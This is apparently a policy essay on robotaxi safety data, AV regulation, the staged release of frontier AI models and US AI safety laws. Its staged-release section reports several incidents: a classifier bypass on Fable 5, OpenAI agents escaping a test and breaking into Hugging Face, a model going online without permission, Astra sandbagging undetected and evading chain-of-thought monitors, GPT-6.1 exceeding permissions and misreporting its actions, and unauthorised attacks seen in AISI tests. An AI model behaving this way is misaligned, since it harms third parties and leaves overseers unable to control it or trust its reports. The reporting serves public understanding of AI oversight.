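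Responses to national surveys are much more negative, though their questions differ. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults and found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 40% of people who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. Riding probably reassures people, but those who were already comfortable were also more likely to ride. Riders are so few that they barely affect the national figure. If the 5% of adults who had ridden had been as wary as everyone else, the share who felt extremely or very comfortable would have been about 5% instead of 7%.

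In national Gallup polls that asked the same question, the share of Americans who see driverless cars as the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025, according to the Miami Herald. Driverless taxis went from tests to daily service in several cities over that period, but this has not visibly persuaded the rest of the country that they are safe.

*Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) describes a survey of more than 3,000 consumers that is the closest thing to a direct comparison. In areas where Waymo operated, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in Waymo areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere. These gaps could be an experience effect like the one in Stockholm, but Waymo chose where to operate and had good reason to begin in places that were already friendly to it. Only a survey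 from before the cars arrived could separate the two explanations, and San Francisco's polls began after the taxis were on its streets.

### What the crash figures compare

The best independent study of Waymo's safety is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' research body that observed drivers' seat belt use in the 1970s. The study began with the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed with the federal government between 2021 and 2024. These include trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, so the researchers kept only the crashes that a person would normally report to the police, 22% of the 736.

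Sixty-four of these crashes involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% lower than human drivers' in the same places, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to include, but even if they had wrongly excluded 20 Waymo crashes, the rate would still be 58% lower.

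Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. It compares crashes that injured someone or set off an air bag with police records for similar streets. A third source is liability insurance claims, which Waymo studied with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises that study.

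| Produced by | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same places | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes on similar streets, raised to allow for unreported injuries | 82% fewer crashes with an injury |
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Claims from drivers in the same postal areas | 92% fewer bodily injury claims |
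| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Claims against recent cars with driver assistance | 90% fewer bodily injury claims |

The choice of baseline changes the size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers but doesn't reverse it. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%.

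Results for a single city are much less reliable. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo claims 90% fewer crashes with injuries, its best result among the three cities where it has driven most. Most of the difference between Waymo's results in San Francisco and Phoenix comes from the human drivers, whose injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.56. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that IIHS's low figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

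The cars have driven too few miles to compare deaths reliably. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles of average human driving would cause about three deaths. The evidence also comes mostly from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco area, which account for 89% of Waymo's miles and don't get much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars have travelled only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand.

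Crash rates also miss failures that affect many cars at once. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's taxis stopped at intersections because they could not cope without traffic lights. A few human drivers might have frozen too, but hundreds would not have done so for the same reason.

The good results also come from only one company and may not hold for its rivals. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and Waymo is the only one that volunteers it. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a rate. An earlier study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in San Francisco, but it covered only about 1.75 million driverless miles for the two companies combined. A newer one, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*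 (2026), compares types of crash, which doesn't require mileage. Its results are consistent with Waymo's finding of especially large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but they can't show how often any company's cars crash.

### Boston and New York

Some cities are trying to set conditions before driverless taxis arrive. After Waymo sent cars to map Boston in 2025, city councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle. The city would also have to study the effects on jobs and safety before allowing a commercial service. The Teamsters union, which represents many professional drivers, supported the proposal. A safety operator costs about as much as a taxi driver, so the requirement would remove most of the reason to run the service.

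New York State law requires a person behind the wheel. In August 2025, New York City gave Waymo a permit to test up to eight cars with a safety specialist on board. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing a limited driverless service in the state outside the city, but she withdrew the proposal the following month because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers' groups had opposed it even though it excluded the city, probably because they expected the city to be next.

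Unions had already fought driverless vehicles in California. In a 2023 Teamsters poll there, 51% of voters said they would be more likely to back an official who supported requiring a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks, while 21% said they would be less likely (Teamsters' *California Voters AB316 Survey Summary Memo* (2023)). The governor vetoed the bill, AB 316, and the DMV's 2026 rules allowed those trucks in the state. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as driverless trucks move from testing to regular use.

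Good crash figures may do little to win over opponents of this kind. A safe robotaxi threatens a taxi driver's income as much as a dangerous one does. Better software also won't satisfy a city councillor who wants a say in what happens on local streets.

### What Congress would take away from the states

Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* reports that the leading federal proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require federal safety standards for manufacturers by September 2027. States and cities could no longer "prohibit in whole or in part" the manufacture, sale or introduction of automated driving systems, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*. Boston's demand for a safety operator would probably count as a partial prohibition, though a court might have to decide.

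The bill would also require manufacturers to report serious crashes to a national database and bar states from requiring them to submit the same data separately. State and local agencies could read the database, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. But companies would have 30 days after a crash to file. California suspended Cruise 22 days after the collision, so under the bill the DMV might have had to decide without a report from the company.

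Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who sponsors the bill, argues that driverless technology is advancing rapidly without a federal framework. Tesla and Honda praised the proposal. Earlier versions failed in 2017 and 2021, and this one passed its first committee vote 12 to 11 in February.

Lawmakers use the early cities to argue both for and against the companies, much as people who disagreed drew evidence from the Wilmington television test. Supporters of a national rule point to a service that already carries passengers in many cities, and to the "patchwork" of state laws it has to follow. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, senators also asked Waymo about its taxis passing stopped school buses in Austin and about the staff in the Philippines who advise its cars remotely.

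Driverless trucks have made more progress. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, which would create the first federal framework for them. Manufacturers would have to show that a truck drives at least as safely as a human-driven one, and a person would have to be on board when it carried hazardous materials or mainly children. The vote is weak evidence of enthusiasm for driverless trucks, because the framework was a small part of a $580 billion bill for roads, bridges and public transport (NACo, 2026). As of June, the committee responsible for car safety had advanced its own vehicle bill without any major provisions on driverless cars, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*.

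Companies can get exemptions from the federal vehicle standards, many of which assume that a car has a driver. Waymo has mostly avoided needing one by using ordinary cars with steering wheels. A manufacturer that wants to remove the steering wheel can apply to build up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. In August 2025 Amazon's Zoox got a narrower exemption that let it demonstrate a taxi with no steering wheel on public roads but not charge for rides. Such an exemption works as a small federal pilot, because the government can limit the number of vehicles and attach conditions.

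### Britain's law and China's pilot cities

Britain passed a national law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before any company was selling driverless rides there. The act requires self-driving vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is stricter than the one in the American comparisons, which use the average for all human drivers in a crash database, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The act also makes a company legally responsible for how its vehicle drives.

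The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, but in 2025 it decided to allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. Waymo and the British company Wayve both announced plans for London. A taxi-like service needs a permit from the national government and the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. London can therefore refuse a service, a power San Francisco did not have. The pilots can still influence the detailed regulations, but Parliament had settled the main principles without them.

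China has let its cities act before the national government on driverless taxis. In 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing allowed the technology company Baidu to charge for rides with nobody at the wheel, and Shenzhen passed its own law on driverless vehicles. In late 2023 the national government invited carmakers and operators to apply together with a city for a national pilot, and it chose nine groups the following year. Taxi drivers in Wuhan complained in 2024 that Baidu's cheap rides were taking their customers. Drivers in American cities have made similar complaints about driverless taxis.

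China's driverless taxi pilots are in large, mostly rich cities whose leaders want the technology to succeed. Wang and Yang found that Chinese pilots tend to give misleading results in these conditions. Beijing's pilot district has also put sensors along its roads to help the cars detect their surroundings. If the central government judges driverless taxis by how well they run there, it may expect too much of them in a poorer city that can't afford the sensors.

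## Staged release of powerful AI models

In a staged release, a developer widens access to an AI system in steps, by user, capability or safeguard. Developers limit early use in these ways because a model put online isn't deployed city by city, whereas Waymo could send its taxis to Phoenix but not Boston. The main examples come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the few frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models).

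A developer might first release a model to fifty selected companies, then to paying subscribers, and eventually to everyone else. It might let the model check code for security flaws but block requests to write an attack. It can also offer different customers the same model with different safeguards. The developer usually decides how long each step lasts, which can be days or months.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

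In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text, but held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

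Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the risks, including a team at Cornell University that had people rate the credibility of text the models wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) gives average scores out of 10 of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The 774-million version, which OpenAI released in August, therefore already had most of the full model's gain in credibility over the 355-million version.

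A developer that stages a release gains time only until someone else builds a similar model. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of OpenAI's full-size model, which they had built with about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused, which could mean that the caution had been unnecessary or that it had worked. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as outsized caution. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected that a good outcome didn't show that the caution was excessive given what people knew in 2019. He also considered the release an early case of the gradual approach that OpenAI now recommends.

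### The case for iterative deployment

In what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, a company releases increasingly capable systems and uses its experience with each to make the next one safer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt and governments time to regulate. If he is right, early deployments should lead to better national rules, because legislators will have seen the technology before they write them. Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security* reports that OpenAI has also applied the idea to cybersecurity, by releasing models carefully, observing real use and strengthening the safeguards.

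Faults should also be cheaper to find early. Suppose a fault affects one session in 10,000 and costs $1,000 each time. A first stage of 50,000 sessions would have a 99% chance of producing at least one case, and would produce about five on average, costing $5,000 in total. Ten million sessions would produce about 1,000 cases, costing $1 million.

The benefit of a staged release depends on someone noticing a fault and the company fixing it before widening access. John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that the most dangerous AI failures are those in which this process breaks down, for instance because faults stay hidden until it is too late to correct them.

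A public release can also lead competitors to release their own models sooner. OpenAI put ChatGPT online as a research preview in November 2022, and Google opened its rival, Bard, to the public the following March. Society may therefore get time to adapt to one model but have less time before the next one arrives.

### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a programme that gave early access to organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so that they could secure important software before attackers had a similar model. The programme began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos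 preview to more partners*.

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

But the slow part was now checking, reporting and patching the flaws partners found, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges. Anthropic released a similarly capable model to the public nine weeks after it announced the preview. If partners had found 3,000 flaws on the first day and could patch 200 a week, 1,200 would still have been open at the public release. The right length for a head start depends on how quickly flaws can be patched, which Anthropic and its partners were in the best position to know.

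The public model, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which only a few Glasswing partners could use. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests and answers. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one.

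Three days later the American government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

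Outsiders found this fault, but much of what the public knows about how serious it was comes from Anthropic. The company said that weaker models could find the same flaws and the technique had not unlocked any of Mythos's special abilities. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If all this is right, the government made a model unavailable to everyone for 19 days over a minor fault, though it could not easily have known on the first day that the fault was minor.

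The preview stage could have done little to reveal the fault, because partners were using Mythos for the same security work that Fable's safeguards were supposed to block.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests. Customers notice such mistakes at once, and Anthropic later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce them. When a safeguard lets an attack through, the victim is probably not a customer and may never find out which model the attacker used. Public use is therefore likely to lead developers to fix overly strict safeguards faster than overly weak ones.

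*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Officials were influencing the stages of release while Congress was still debating whether to pass a general AI safety law.

Anthropic has kept the two-product arrangement. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the public model passes many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, while vetted organisations can apply for looser safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, the same model scored 74.6% as Fable 5.2 and 75.3% as Mythos 5.2, so the safeguards barely reduced performance for legitimate users there. By default, Anthropic keeps data from both models for 30 days to monitor safety (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). It can therefore look for patterns of misuse that outsiders cannot see.

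### Astra and Argon

OpenAI planned much shorter stages for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its voluntary safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Some cybersecurity customers got access two days later, and other paying customers were to follow, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*. Even this wait annoyed users, and Altman apologised for it (TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

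OpenAI staged the release of Astra's cyber functions separately. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch the model could review code for security flaws but would not create exploits. A small group of testers, including the American government, got the full cyber capabilities first. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group included organisations that protect critical infrastructure but declined to name them, so journalists and legislators can't ask them what went wrong.

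OpenAI published many of its own test results, including some unflattering ones. When testers tried to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards had to catch the rest, about one request in twelve.

Astra was also better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall, but good test results are weaker evidence of safety if a model can hide what it is doing during the test.

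Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but limited access to vetted cybersecurity experts. Its Fairwind programme restricts use to approved teams within each organisation and forbids partners to share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google planned to give access next to paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers, but gave no date.

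Google also volunteered early access to the American government and planned to collect testers' feedback before a wider release. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports Google's claim that testers had already found a flaw in hospital software that exposed personal information. A company's launch announcement is more likely to mention such successes than testers' complaints.

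### Failures before release

In July, OpenAI's agents accidentally escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The accident happened before the first stage of any release. At least one of the models was unreleased, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Limiting the number of customers could not have protected Hugging Face, because no customers were involved.

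OpenAI learned from the accident. It paused some training for two weeks, delayed Astra and built a new test based on what had happened. In the test, models faced extremely difficult tasks and could cheat by attacking the security systems around them. Sol tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Iterative deployment should produce this kind of improvement, but in this case another company suffered part of the harm.

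On 20 September, an internal research model that OpenAI was still training accessed the internet, although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its permissions and did not always accurately disclose its actions. OpenAI had made the model more persistent on difficult tasks, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions.

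The decision shows that a frontier developer will sometimes hold back a product because of its own tests. But outsiders learned about the problem mainly from Jain's remarks to the Wall Street Journal, and OpenAI decided for itself what counted as good enough.

### What independent testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reached a less reassuring conclusion about Astra than OpenAI had. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in AISI's simulations, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

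OpenAI's earlier test for cheating, also run without active safeguards, ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results can be correct, because the tasks differed. A developer that has just had an accident will look hard for that failure, and its next model may improve on it while getting worse at something else. AISI tested Astra before its release but reported these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the first customers got access.

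METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face accident and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test would score them. Without this investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked another company.

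Such checks still depend heavily on the developer's cooperation. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report. METR also has trouble keeping up with the models. It measures them by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks they can complete, and it estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

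### Compared with earlier deployments

| | Stockholm charge, 2006 | Wilmington television, 2008 | GM air-bag cars, 1974–76 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Imposed, with a referendum afterwards | Stations volunteered, viewers had no vote | Buyers chose, child passengers did not | Customers choose, possible victims of misuse do not |
| Representative users | All drivers, but in a city with excellent public transport | No, few homes relied on antennas | No, mostly buyers of large cars | No, security organisations and then paying customers |
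| Reversibility | Easy, and the charge stopped after seven months | Hard, since the switch was permanent | GM could stop selling but not easily remove bags already sold | OpenAI can cut off access but can't undo an attack |
| Who measures | City officials and independent researchers | The FCC, broadcasters and the city | GM and the federal government | Mostly OpenAI, with some outside tests |
| Who can stop it | Voters and elected politicians | The FCC and the stations | GM | OpenAI, and probably the federal government |

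Astra's release most resembles that of the air-bag cars, because in both cases the manufacturer chose the first users and produced much of the evidence, but the commercial incentives are nearly opposite. GM said it lost money on every air-bag system, so it had little reason to sell more, whereas an AI developer earns more with each new group of customers it admits. Legislators therefore have more reason to worry that the company will move to the next stage before anyone has learned much from the last than that it will end the trial too soon.

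In Stockholm, anyone could see that there were fewer cars on the roads, and researchers could count them without the city's permission, but only OpenAI can count how many people ask Astra for help with an attack.

### Whether people who use AI want fewer rules

Living with Stockholm's congestion charge made residents more willing to keep it. But the proposed national rules for AI are mostly safety mandates, so a person could come to like a chatbot and still want its maker to face strict rules.

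Experts on AI seem to feel this way. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found through AI conferences (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Asked whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts said not far enough. Yet 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts are not ordinary heavy users, though, and some of them study AI's dangers professionally.

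In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll of American adults, 51% had used AI tools to research a topic and 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Even if the other 49% all thought so, the remaining 25 points must have come from people who had used AI for research. So at least about half of these ordinary users wanted the government to do more.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of respondents supported requiring independent safety standards even if this slowed development. If the share using AI for research was still 51%, at least 73% of those users must have supported the requirement. The minimum would be higher if that share had grown.

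Demand for such rules was already strong before the 2026 releases. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025. Given a choice, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

None of this shows whether using AI changes a person's opinion of regulation. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share of people using AI for research rose by 14 points in the year to March 2026, while the share wanting more regulation rose by 5. Suppose 69% of the new users had wanted more regulation at first, like everyone else, and trying AI had reduced this to 49%. The overall figure would still have reached 74% if the share among all other adults had risen to 78%, perhaps because of the news. AI use would then have reduced support for more regulation,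 even though both national figures rose.

A panel like Annenberg's would help, because researchers could compare people who started using AI between two survey rounds with people who did not. But those who started may already have been growing more relaxed about AI. A better comparison would use employers that introduced AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their workers' opinions.

### Why a first stage is not a pilot town

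Stockholm's congestion charge mainly affected people who lived in or near the city, and researchers could compare them with people in Helsinki. But an AI model released to customers in one country can help someone attack a hospital in another, and an online release leaves few places without the model for comparison. A developer could create a comparison group by giving access first to randomly chosen customers, but then it couldn't favor the ones it trusts most.

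Choosing trustworthy customers also makes the first stage a poor guide to misuse. If one member of the public in 10,000 would use a model for an attack but no vetted security team would, the first stage will show no attacks whether it has 50 teams or 500. The pilot towns in the earlier example included some unfavourable places, whereas careful vetting tries to remove every dangerous user. Vetted teams can show what an attacker could do by searching for ways around the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, but they can't show how many people would try.

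Rare and severe harms are the hardest to find through staged release. Suppose one session in 100 million leads to a disaster that costs $10 billion. A first stage of a million sessions has only a 1% chance of including one, while a billion sessions would lead to about ten. The company in the earlier example could afford to discover a fault from five cases that cost $1,000 each, but here even a single case would be the disaster that the staged release was supposed to prevent. Evidence about such harms has to come mainly from near misses and from tests that try to provoke the dangerous behaviour safely, such as those on which OpenAI and AISI ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders.

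## From company promises and state laws to national AI rules

A test that provokes dangerous behaviour is much more useful if the developer has said beforehand which results would make it stop. Frontier developers do this in a safety framework, a document that describes the dangerous abilities they test for, the safeguards they will add as models become more capable, and who decides. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Three American states have since required them by law, and Congress is considering a national safety mandate built around them.

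### What became binding, and when

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those laboratories use for dangerous germs, and promised to pause if the safeguards for a more capable model weren't ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The companies could rewrite these documents at any time, and they risked only their reputations if they broke them.

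At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by the spring of 2025. No company faced a penalty for missing the deadline.

The European Union's AI Act made part of this binding in August 2025. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Those who sign an accompanying code of practice agree to write a framework and give it to the regulator, but they don't have to publish more than a summary. Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the act.

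California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require publication. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the two laws' transparency provisions as substantially identical. Illinois copied these provisions in SB 315 and added a duty to hire an outside auditor. The Illinois law sets few audit requirements beyond competent auditors who follow generally accepted standards, and the developer pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing developers as little trouble as possible.

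| Step | What companies are asked to do | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Follow its own limits and pause if safeguards fall behind | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework and stay within its limits | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and code, 2025 | Reduce severe risks, and write a framework if they sign the code | The act, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
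| California's SB 53, 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | State law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | State law |
| Illinois's SB 315, not yet in effect in mid-2026 | Much the same, plus an outside audit | State law |

### The pledge that no law protected

Supporters of such a rule can say that leading companies already do what it requires, so it must be workable. This argument helped in California. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and other companies were already doing.

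But a rule that companies already follow may not change much. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that also banned the release of any model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The governor then negotiated a version closer to California's, without the ban. Bullock notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory, general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

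In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause pledge from its policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53, which had been in force for less than eight weeks, requires a company to publish and justify any important change to its framework, but doesn't prevent the change. Anthropic had in any case written a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and treated the policy containing the pledge as voluntary.

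The state law therefore required the easier part of Anthropic's practice, publishing a document, and left the harder part to the company. On this evidence, the complaint that codification only requires what firms already do is largely right. It may even understate the problem, because Anthropic could stop doing something it had promised for more than two years without breaking the law.

A binding pause rule may still be workable. Suppose that a company that pauses alone loses 10 in business and gains only 1 from reduced risk, because its rivals carry on. If all the companies pause, each loses 3 and gains 6 from the lower risk. Overall, a company would lose 9 by keeping its pledge alone and gain 3 under a rule that bound everyone. A single firm's early practice is good evidence about a duty such as publication, which costs about the same whatever rivals do, but poor evidence about a duty whose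 cost depends mainly on whether rivals have it too.

### Two defeats in Congress and an executive order

Congress considered blocking state AI laws before it considered what should replace them. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led an attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed.

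In November 2025, President Trump was still demanding "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, as quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). The following month he signed Executive Order 14365, which required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money.

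An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the White House also sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a plan to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" while leaving states their general consumer and child protection laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The framework opposed a new federal AI regulator and relied instead on existing agencies and industry-led standards. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a bill with similar preemption and added protections for children and artists. She had earlier proposed the amendment that removed the ten-year moratorium, so at least one of the 99 senators who voted for it was willing to accept preemption that came with protections.

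### Pressure on Utah and Colorado

The administration had more success with individual states. On 12 February, five weeks before it published its own framework, it sent a letter opposing Utah's HB 286. The bill failed, but its author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast. He plans to bring the bill back. One primary is weak evidence of what Utah Republicans think of AI, but opposing the White House on it evidently didn't keep him from winning.

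Colorado had passed a different kind of law in 2024, aimed at preventing discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law had dropped important safety and testing requirements.

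Federal pressure was probably not the only reason, since Polis had signed the original law with reservations and asked the legislature to change it well before the executive order. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power. By late November the administration had influenced state legislators but had not won a ruling that any state AI law was invalid.

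### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and on 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish frameworks, report safety incidents and undergo outside audits.

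According to Bullock, some of the draft's transparency provisions matched those of SB 53 almost word for word. Trahan's office said in a document that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalising these laws and preempting them.

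*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters. The country's main labour federation and several consumer groups objected to the preemption. So did some AI safety groups that liked much of the rest of the draft. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft couldn't serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

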